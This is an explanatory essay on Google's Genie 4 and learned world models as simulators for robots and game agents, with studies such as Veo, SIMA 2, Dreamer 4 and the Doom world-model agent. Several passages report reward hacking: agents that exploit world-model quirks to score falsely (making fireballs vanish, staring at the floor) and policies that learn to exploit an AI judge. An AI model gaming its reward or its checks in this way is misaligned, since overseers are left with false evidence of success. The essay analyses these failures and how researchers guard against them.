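Two runs with the pipette might differ only in the position of the tip, which is directly above the centre of a well in one run and 5 millimetres to the side in the other. A standard lab plate has 96 wells, each about 7 millimetres across, with their centres 9 millimetres apart. The target well ends 3.5 millimetres from its centre and the next one begins at 5.5 millimetres, so the misplaced tip is above the plastic rim between them. A useful simulator has to show that the liquid should land on the rim in the second run.

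If the picture shows 40 centimetres of the bench across its 1,280 pixels, a difference of 5 millimetres is only 16 pixels. A caption that reads "the arm dispenses the liquid into the well" makes the model more likely to ignore those pixels, or even to move the well under the tip.

Suppose that, on a real robot, the aligned run succeeds 95% of the time and the misaligned run 2% of the time. In the simulator, the caption raises the misaligned run's success rate to 90% and leaves the aligned run's at 95%. A policy that misses by 5 millimetres in half of its attempts would then succeed in 92.5% of simulated runs but only 48.5% of real ones. The drop in performance from simulation to the physical world is called the *sim-to-real gap*, and here it is 44 percentage points.

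Training would suffer too, because good aim raises the success rate by 93 percentage points in reality but only 5 in the simulator. Telling the simulator's 95% from its 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 220 runs of each kind, while a handful would be enough on a real bench. If the simulator shows both runs as equally successful, as in 雷峰网's version of the example, the policy can't learn to aim.

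A better judge would not solve this. SiliconANGLE describes how Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's reasoning model for robots, watches live video to decide when a task is complete and, after a mistake, can resume from the last step that went right. With a physical robot, the camera records what happened, so a closer look at the video can reveal a missed well. With Genie 4, the judge could describe the video accurately and still be wrong about the physics, because Genie 4 generated the video partly from the caption.

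Captions could instead describe only the attempt, such as "the arm lowers the pipette and presses the plunger". Better still, the simulator could get no text about the task, as in the SIMA tests that The Decoder described. Either change should help, but probably not completely, because the training videos also affect what the model generates. People who film themselves pipetting mostly upload successful attempts, so a model trained on such footage may show liquid ending up in the well even if nobody asks for it.

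### Counterfactual tests and independent checkers

雷峰网 recommends a *counterfactual test* to detect false success. The tester keeps the starting scene fixed, changes one action, and checks whether the outcome changes as it should.

The pipette test could cover a range of distances. Let $S(\delta)$ be the share of runs in which the liquid ends up in the well when the tip is $\delta$ millimetres off centre. On a real bench, $S(\delta)$ should stay close to 1 for small errors and fall steeply at around 3.5 millimetres, where the well ends. If the simulated curve stays high at 5 millimetres, the model isn't using the tip's position to determine the outcome.

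Genie 4 users can't press a key to move a robot arm by a millimetre, but they can supply the opening image. A tester could photograph a real arm at seven distances from 0 to 6 millimetres and give Genie 4 each photo with the same text. Each position would need perhaps 20 runs, because the model samples its frames at random. At ten seconds per run, the 140 runs would cost about $140. This would test only one part of a robot's job, but the results would be easy to compare with those from a real bench. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Genie 4.

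雷峰网 also suggests checking with a program that doesn't rely on Gemini. Board games suit this because their rules are exact. In ordinary checkers, each side starts with 12 pieces, and the total can only go down. If a piece jumps over an opponent's piece, the next position must have one piece fewer. Given the previous position and the intended move, a program can work out where every piece should be. It would have to be told which game Apollo is playing, though, because jumped pieces stay on the board in Chinese checkers.

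A rules program can confirm that the piece reached the right square but not that Apollo could have carried it there. If the piece floated half a centimetre below the fingers, the final position would still be legal. For arms and containers, 雷峰网 proposes checking the position, contact points and number of objects, with a separate model of the forces if necessary.

The same analysis acknowledges a weakness in these checks. A checker that measures the liquid level from Genie 4's frames will find a full well if Genie 4 drew one. An independent check needs evidence from another source, such as a physics engine given the same movements or a sample of trials on a real robot.

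### The Veo study: simulated scores against real trials

Google DeepMind has collected such evidence for an earlier video model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), its Gemini Robotics team adapted the video generator Veo to take robot actions as input and produce several matching camera views. A policy receives these views and chooses the robot's next movements, and Veo then generates what the cameras would see. The equation above describes this loop, which the Apollo demonstration lacks.

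The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. The simulator predicted the policies' relative performance well. In ordinary scenes, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of about 0.9.

A high correlation can hide mistakes between policies that are close together, so robotics researchers often add a measure called *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of test environments built in conventional simulators:

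$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ is its simulated rate, and $N$ is the number of policies. The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If three policies have real rates of 80%, 60% and 55% and simulated rates of 50%, 30% and 35%, the simulator reverses only the last two, which differ by 5 points in reality. The MMRV is then (0 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or 3.3 points. A simulator that reversed the whole order would score 23.3. The MMRV therefore rises only slightly when a simulator swaps two similar policies, and much more when it ranks a bad policy above a good one.

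The Veo team also used image editing to add unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and distractions to photographs of real scenes. The simulator predicted which of these changes would harm a policy's performance most. The team could also look for dangerous behaviour without putting anybody at risk. Generated worlds are well suited to this work because even if the details of a simulated failure are somewhat wrong, engineers can treat it as a warning and investigate with a real robot.

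The study is the best evidence that a Google video model can test robots, but its results don't apply directly to Genie 4. The team had trained its version of Veo on robot data, and the policy's actions controlled the video. The team also reported difficulty with contact involving small objects, which handling a pipette or a checkers piece requires.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so the simulated car receives the shape of its surroundings in a form its software can use directly.

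Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing a change in words. Changing how the car drives allows counterfactual tests. For example, engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and simulate what might have happened if it had gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct a street from recordings do this poorly when the new route is far from the original, because they have no images from there. A generative model can fill in the missing views.

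The main appeal of simulation is that it can recreate rare events, such as the elephant on the road and the tornado that heise online mentions. Waymo's cars could drive for many years without encountering either, and no company would stage them for a test.

Simulating driving also avoids some of the contact problem that comes with robot hands, which have to touch things to do their job. A car has to avoid hitting things, so the simulator mostly needs to get positions and speeds right. Engineers can calculate the car's own movement from its steering and brakes with well-tested equations.

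But simulations of rare events are the hardest to check. An engineer can compare simulated braking with thousands of real examples, but hardly any recordings show how an elephant reacts to an approaching driverless car. If the simulated elephant always stands still, the car may pass a test that a real elephant would make much harder. Waymo's announcement included examples but no measurement of how closely its software's behaviour in the simulator matched its behaviour on the road.

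### Training inside learned simulators

Some research groups have gone further and trained policies with generated experience, then tested them on physical robots. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) learned from 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 scenes and can generate more than 20 seconds of consistent video of an arm at work. The team ran a policy inside the model on unfamiliar instructions and objects, then trained the policy on its successful attempts. The policy's success rate rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

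*World-Gymnast* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the most relevant comparison with conventional simulation. It trains a policy by trial and error inside a video world model, while a separate vision-language model classifies each attempt as a success or failure. On a physical robot, this policy did up to twice as well as one trained in a conventional simulator and up to 18 times as well as one that only imitated demonstrations. These are best cases from a single type of robot, and ratios as large as 18 tend to arise when the weaker policy hardly ever succeeds.

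World-Gymnast uses the same kind of AI judge that worries 雷峰网, but it still worked, probably for two reasons. The policy's actions controlled the video, so the video could show when a grasp missed. The team also finished with real trials, which would have exposed a policy that had learned to exploit the judge. As far as Google has described it, the Apollo demonstration has neither safeguard.

### What a physics engine does better

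A physics engine for robotics, such as the widely used MuJoCo, calculates forces and keeps a record of them. Consider a gripper that holds a 300-gram mug between two fingers. The mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. Friction can support it only if

$$2\mu F \geq mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $F$ is the force from each finger, and $mg$ is the weight. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. With less, the mug slips, and no caption can change this.

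However, the engine's answer is only as accurate as its inputs. If the real mug is wet and $\mu$ is 0.3, each finger needs to press with 4.9 newtons. A policy that learned to press with 4 newtons would always succeed in the simulation but drop the real mug. Engineers usually handle this part of the sim-to-real gap by varying the friction during training, so the policy learns a grip that works over the whole range. Genie 4 has no $\mu$ to vary. A user could type that the mug is slippery, but couldn't tell how slippery the model had made it.

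Many engines also look artificial, which can confuse a policy that depends on cameras, and they need special methods for liquids and cloth. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, adds that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures the properties that decide whether a task succeeds. Genie 4 users avoid this work, but they have little way of knowing whether the model captured those properties.

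AI is now reducing that labour too. Rao reports that Argon can build calibrated simulations from a robot's camera feed, from video filmed by a person at work, or even from a sketch on paper. In one experiment, Argon controlled Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which had to drop drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo and practised balancing Spot on three legs there. The physical robot then stepped on the real pedal and dropped the can inside. Google's published example used a physics engine rather than generated video to practise a task in which a real robot could have fallen over.

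In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot models to follow language models, learning first by imitating an enormous number of examples and then by trial and error in simulation. For the second stage, he favours conventional simulators built from real scenes. World-Gymnast's results are evidence against that choice, at least for the tasks it tried. But its comparison depends on how good the conventional simulator was, and tools like Argon should make such simulators better.

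爱范儿 sees value in robots practising in Genie's worlds if the model simulates physics accurately. For Apollo's board game, a physics engine can already simulate most of the physics accurately, since the pieces are rigid and the board is flat. The opponent would be much harder to simulate, because a person might hesitate, lean over the board or reach for a piece while Apollo's hand is above it, and nobody can write equations for all of that. In the heise online interview, Parker-Holder says world models have the greatest potential in this area, once robots can reliably grasp objects and walk.

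## SIMA: training software agents in generated worlds

Google has put a working policy inside Genie 3, whereas no policy controlled the robot in the Apollo demonstration, as far as Google has described it. The policy is SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), a software agent that plays 3D games. The first version, from 2024, learned to follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in a range of games. It saw only the pixels on the screen and acted only through a keyboard and mouse, so it suits Genie, which produces a picture and accepts key presses.

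### Errands in a warehouse

Google tested SIMA in Genie 3 when it announced the model in August 2025. *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch story, gives two of SIMA's goals, which were to approach a bright green trash compactor and walk to a packed red forklift in a generated warehouse. SIMA succeeded in all three cases that Google described.

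According to Google DeepMind, Genie 3 wasn't given SIMA's goal, so it had no instruction that could make it place the forklift in SIMA's path, as a caption might. The test also depended on Genie 3's consistency, because the forklift had to stay in one place while SIMA walked towards it.

Still, three short tasks chosen by the company are weak evidence, and walking up to a large, brightly coloured object is about the easiest thing an agent can do in a 3D world. Harder tasks may not have been possible. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Genie 3 supports only camera actions and one generic "interact" button. SIMA could reach the forklift but had no controls for driving it. SIMA also learned nothing in the warehouse, because Google was only testing skills the agent already had.

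### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025. According to the technical report, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, trained further on recordings of people playing games. The recordings include the instructions and the players' key presses. SIMA 2 writes its actions as text, which a program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys.

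Without the extra training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the team's automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate in the games it had trained on and came close to human players. It also completed some tasks in games it had never trained on, including 26 of 50 task types in Minecraft. The training weakened some of Gemini's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower than the original model on a set of competition mathematics problems.

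Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and described playing in real time from visual input alone as "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was open-minded about its use for robots, but said the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

### Gemini sets the tasks and marks them

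People recorded most of SIMA 2's training data, which is slow and has to be done again for each new game. The team therefore tried to let the agent learn from its own attempts:

1. One Gemini model looks at the scene and sets a task that SIMA 2 can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the recording and gives a score from 0 to 100. It takes off marks for unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success.
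4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. The task setter can see which skills are weak and set more tasks that use them.

The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, which included picking up sticks and putting out a campfire. After several rounds, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

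Those scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had guided the training, so they could partly reflect the agent learning behavior that the judge scores highly. A second ASKA experiment is more convincing because the game's rules, not Gemini, determined whether the agent could build a shelter. The task setter chose the practice tasks, and afterwards the researchers told the agent what to build and watched how far it got. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had.

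The team divided the worlds generated by Genie 3 into urban ones for training and natural ones held out for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom outdoors. After training, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The SIMA Team calls this the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, one that can generate any kind of environment.

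I think the transfer from city streets to forests is real but modest evidence, because Genie 3 generated both. If the agent had learned a habit that works only because of a flaw in Genie 3, that habit would probably work in the forests too. A stronger test would check whether the agent plays an ordinary game better after training in Genie than it did before. The team does not appear to have reported such a test.

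There is no comparable result for Genie 4. Google DeepMind mentions SIMA on the model's page only under "Future applications", as an example of an agent that could learn new skills in Genie 4's worlds.

### The agent that put out fireballs by moving

The danger of learning inside a world model has been known since the term took on its modern use. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive in a room from the game *Doom* while monsters threw fireballs from the far side. The agent's score is the number of time steps it stays alive, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

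"World Models" (2018) trained a model on recordings of 10,000 games played at random. The model compressed each frame to 64 numbers, then predicted the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside the model.

In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in *Doom* itself. The model was trained on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches, and the controller learned to reach those situations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such an agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

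Any search for a high score has this tendency. Write the score of a policy $\pi$ inside the model as its real score plus an error:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Suppose 1,000 policies would each actually survive for 200 steps, and the model's estimates are typically 100 steps too high or too low. The policy with the highest estimate will seem to survive for about 520 steps. It is no better than the others; its survival was just overestimated the most, and this overestimate grows as more policies are searched.

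Ha and Schmidhuber addressed the problem by making the learned world more random. Their model gave probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controlled how often it chose unlikely ones. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 reduces this to about one in 3.5 billion, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to 13%.

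| Temperature | Average score in the learned world | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in training had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so its score there didn't depend on its actions. At 1.15, tricks that depended on one precise prediction stopped working reliably, so the agent had to learn to dodge.

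Scores in the learned world fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by testing in the real game. Such testing is easy in *Doom*, but a robotics team uses a simulator largely to avoid testing in the real world.

Randomness also doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. An agent trained in Microsoft's *Quake II* model, for example, could learn to get rid of enemies by staring at the floor. Genie's longer memory makes this trick slower but doesn't rule it out. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a more direct remedy, World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the improved policy's attempts back into the world model's training. This corrects the model in the situations the policy now encounters.

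### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

Hafner and colleagues' agent, Dreamer 4, is the best demonstration so far that practice inside a learned model can produce a difficult skill. The task is to get a diamond in Minecraft, starting with nothing in a new random world, which requires collecting wood, making tools, mining and smelting iron, and digging deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

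*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, Dreamer 3, found diamonds by playing the real game for 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 trained without playing the game, using 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their actions and a log of events such as picking up an item. From these it learned a world model, a first policy that imitated the players, and a reward model that predicts when a task is complete. The policy then improved by trial and error inside the world model.

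Several design choices limit cheating. Each practice run starts from a real recorded moment. The training penalizes the policy for straying far from the policy trained to imitate people, which keeps it near situations the world model has seen. The team also trained the world model's predictions on ordinary play rather than on clips selected for success, to avoid what it calls "optimistic generations", in which actions succeed when they should fail, as with the pipette that always hits the well.

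In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning from recordings alone. A policy built on Google's Gemma 3, which imitated the same players without practice, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, the best follow-up in 2026, which does not practise inside a model. Instead, a video model generates what a successful player would see next, and a second network works out which actions would produce it. Trained on recordings, Mirror found diamonds in seven of 128 games (5.5%), matching the earlier total of seven in about an eighth as many games.

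Ryu and colleagues take this as support for their way of dividing the work. It may be, but Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and builds on one from Nvidia, while Dreamer 4 has 2 billion in total and learned only from Minecraft. Mirror also uses a hand-written program that reads the inventory and health and gives the video model its next step. The comparison doesn't show that practice inside a model can't lead to further progress, and researchers could combine the two approaches.

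AI can do more in Minecraft than either result shows. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that won the real game in roughly 24,000 calls to the model. The diamond task is interesting because it is limited to recordings, much like the work of a robotics team that can't let a half-trained robot operate freely.

### An unlimited supply of worlds

Google's main argument for training agents in Genie is the number of worlds it can generate. The abstract for NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Dreamer 4 trained its agent in one game, whereas an agent trained in a generated sweet shop, harbour and glacier should learn habits that don't depend on any one of them. SIMA 2's improvement in natural worlds is consistent with this.

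But more worlds help only if their tasks are at the right level of difficulty. In a common training method, the agent tries each task several times and learns from the differences between attempts. If it succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 92% of cases, leaving no differences to learn from. At a success rate of 50%, all eight attempts have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. *GenEnv* (2025) trains a simulator to generate tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. Its agent reached 54.5% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, compared with 14.2% for the model it started from. Some of that gain would have come from any training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of choosing tasks well.

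Variety also can't remove errors that all the worlds share. If Genie lets people walk through closed doors, an agent trained in 10,000 different buildings will learn in every one of them that it can do the same.

The reward is a bigger difficulty. *Doom* ends when the player dies, and Minecraft's recordings came with a log of events. A Genie world has neither, so SIMA 2 uses Gemini to judge success from the picture. Suppose Gemini is right 90% of the time and the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, Gemini would approve 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so more than two thirds of the approved attempts would be failures. If the agent succeeded half the time, 90% of the approvals would be correct. Gemini's approvals are therefore least reliable for new skills, which are the ones an unlimited curriculum is supposed to teach.

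In Genie 4, the guiding agent might also help SIMA complete its task if the text mentioned the task, so anyone training SIMA there would want to leave it out.

The one-minute limit also restricts which tasks an agent can practice. An agent has time to find a mushroom, and some of SIMA 2's game tasks lasted only a few seconds, but building a shelter or finding a diamond takes longer. Nor can an agent learn in a minute that a tool left behind at the start will be needed half an hour later.

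Dreamer 4, whose world model remembers only 9.6 seconds, shows a partial way around this. In training, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.3%, so at 20 steps per second a reward one minute away counts for $0.997^{1200}$, or about 3%, of an immediate one. The agent learned short tasks, which a fixed list of prompts put in order. Genie could also provide short tasks by starting each session from a picture of a later stage. But Dreamer 4 could take its starting points from thousands of hours of real games in which players had reached those stages. A single picture of a mine doesn't show how much iron the player is carrying or where the way out is.

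## Google's claim that Genie 4 is a step towards AGI

On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Parker-Holder and Fruchter used almost the same words about Genie 3 in August 2025, but called world models themselves the stepping stone. The new wording puts more emphasis on what agents could do inside the worlds.

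Google adds only that training and testing agents in truer-to-life environments brings their use in the physical world closer. Written out in full, the argument probably needs four premises:

1. A general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world.
2. Learning to act there takes practice in many different situations.
3. Generated worlds can supply that practice.
4. Skills learned in generated worlds carry over to the physical one.

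If all four hold, Genie 4 would help agents the way a flight simulator helps pilots, and it wouldn't need to be intelligent itself to do so.

Google also claims that a model that can simulate the world understands it. The NeurIPS abstract credits Genie 3 with "a rich understanding of the world", and Google promoted a podcast about how world model capabilities are "helping AI understand reality". On this view, the world model is part of the intelligent system rather than a place to train it. Either claim could be true without the other. A flight simulator trains pilots without understanding flight, and a model that understood physics perfectly might be too slow to use for training.

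### The TechRadar objection

In TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* (2026), Eric Hal Schwartz called Genie 4 extraordinary and accepted that there was science behind Google's statement, but remained sceptical. The column's headline includes the objection that "creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one".

This is a good objection to the claim about understanding, but the sentence Schwartz quotes from Google is about practice for agents, where the objection applies only indirectly. Pilots can trust a flight simulator because engineers have compared it with real aircraft. A generated world that only looks right could teach an agent the wrong lessons, and in the original Physics-IQ tests, videos that looked more realistic were not more physically accurate.

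According to the column's subheading, impressive simulations are also far from human-level intelligence. Google could agree, since a stepping stone to AGI can still be far from it. But this also makes Google's phrase hard to refute, because it doesn't specify how much closer Genie 4 brings AGI or by when.

Schwartz also complains that Google can't announce an AI achievement without mentioning AGI. The repeated wording gives this complaint some support. In the 15 months between the two announcements, the most relevant result Google published was SIMA 2's improvement inside Genie 3's worlds, which is interesting but preliminary.

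### A proof that general agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. An agent with a narrower range of goals might not need one, because it could learn by trial and error which action works in which situation, without predicting anything. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind.

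Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step, or else find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with a limited error:

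$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a wet mug slips from a robot's gripper 30% of the time. The robot can press a green button, which wins if at most $k$ of the next 100 grasps slip, or a red button, which wins if more than $k$ slip. It can't influence the slips, so its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. At $k = 10$ a good agent presses red, and at $k = 50$ it presses green. A perfect agent switches from red to green at $k = 30$, which reveals the slip rate even if the agent has never explicitly predicted it.

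With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within 22 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, 7 points for 101 steps and about 2 points for 1,001 steps. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. Agents that care only about the next step don't need an accurate model. To choose the better of two grips for a single attempt, they only have to know which is better, whether the success rates are 90% and 20% or 55% and 50%.

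The assumptions are demanding, since real agents fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore also tested agents with such failures, in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error of the model extracted from these agents still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole environment, which is closer to a robot's situation.

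The proof shows that a general agent must contain a world model, but not that building a world model brings anyone closer to a general agent. Genie 4 itself pursues no goals. The proof also doesn't show that a company has to build a world model separately, because an agent could acquire one through any training that makes it competent. The model an agent needs covers changes of state, such as whether a mug is in the gripper or on the floor, but doesn't have to include the reflections on the mug.

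By the same reasoning, an agent that becomes very good at long tasks in Genie 4 will contain a model of Genie 4, including its mistakes. Suppose mugs slip 5% of the time in Genie 4 but 30% of the time in a real kitchen, and the agent has to deliver 20 mugs without dropping any. It can carry them one at a time, or use a tray that works in 25% of attempts in either place. In Genie 4, carrying them one at a time succeeds 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, so the agent learns to ignore the tray. In the real kitchen, that method succeeds 0.7²⁰ = 0.08% of the time, and the tray would succeed about 300 times as often.

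### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Genie 4 predicts frames well enough to look convincing. To test whether a model that predicts well also understands what it predicts, researchers need a case where they know the true law behind the data.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

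The team then tested whether the model had learned the law behind these movements:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$F$ is the force between a planet and its sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The team trained the model further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest. If the model already organized its knowledge around masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor.

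In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the team used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

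Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal next moves. The model had originally been trained only to predict the next move, and it had learned about as much of the board as that required. A video model could likewise learn little more about a scene than it needs to draw the next frame.

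*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the model at first treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. It never learned a good map of space, so it couldn't work out distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data to make the model more robust to its own errors.

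After these changes, what the model represented depended on how much history it was given. With 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, which is similar to how Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It represented the gravitational force almost perfectly when given only two positions, which are enough in principle because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

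So an ordinary transformer can learn forces, which helps Google's case. But the model with the long history predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting models by prediction accuracy would have favoured the one that didn't learn forces. Genie 4 also can't just cut its history to two frames, because it would forget everything behind the user.

The difference matters most when an agent acts, because agents constantly change what would otherwise happen. If a planet could fire a rocket, a model that included the forces could predict its new path, but one that only continued ellipses could not.

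Neither experiment tested a video model. Genie 4 has learned from far more varied material than orbits, and it may have learned some physical regularities well. But Google's public evidence of understanding is mainly realistic output, and the orbit experiments show that even nearly perfect output isn't enough to establish understanding.

### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks pixel prediction is the wrong task. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that AMI has $1.03 billion in funding.

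In a keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, published in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), LeCun gave the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. He advised the audience to abandon generative models for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs).

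A JEPA has an encoder $E$ that turns a frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and a predictor $F$ that predicts the next representation instead of the next picture. With actions included, a simple version is:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = F\big(E(o_t),\, a_t\big), \qquad \text{error} = \big\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - E(o_{t+1}) \big\rVert$$

If a robot reaches for a cup beside a window, a model that predicts pixels has to draw the leaves moving outside, while a JEPA's encoder can leave them out and keep the cup and the gripper. Training has to prevent the encoder from giving every frame the same representation, which would reduce the prediction error to zero but make the encoder useless.

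The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the model has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on 62 hours of robot data, it could control a Franka robot arm without any data from that robot or training for the specific task. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to that of the picture.

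*RoboJEPA* (2026), published in October, keeps the V-JEPA encoder unchanged and enlarges the predictor to billions of parameters. The extra computation is manageable partly because the model doesn't have to reconstruct pixels at every step. This matters for planning because a robot that compares 500 plans of five steps each needs 2,500 predictions before it moves. At Genie 4's 42 milliseconds per frame, making them one after another would take 105 seconds.

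The evidence for JEPAs so far comes from much narrower tasks than those LeCun hopes they will handle. Tech Times reports that late-May preprints from his own circle showed that current models are still brittle.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have replied to the keynote. One reasonable answer is that the camera example is a problem for a model that must predict the one correct next frame, while Genie 4 only has to sample a plausible one. LeCun could still object that generating unpredictable details wastes much of the model's capacity.

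In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter describes Genie predicting how a mirror will look as the user walks around, or how light will reflect from a wooden floor. This suggests a second answer, that details can force a model to learn something useful. To draw the mirror correctly from every angle, the model has to represent where the mirror, the furniture and the viewer are. An encoder that drops details can also drop ones that matter, such as glare that shows a robot the kitchen floor is wet.

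*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sensibly argues that the right level of abstraction depends on what is useful for prediction and decisions. SIMA takes pixels as input, so it can't practise in a model that produces only representations, but a robot choosing its next movement doesn't need a finished picture. LeCun's argument therefore mainly challenges the idea that generating pixels is the way to understanding. Even if he is right, Genie 4 could still be useful for practice.

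### Does AGI have to act in the physical world?

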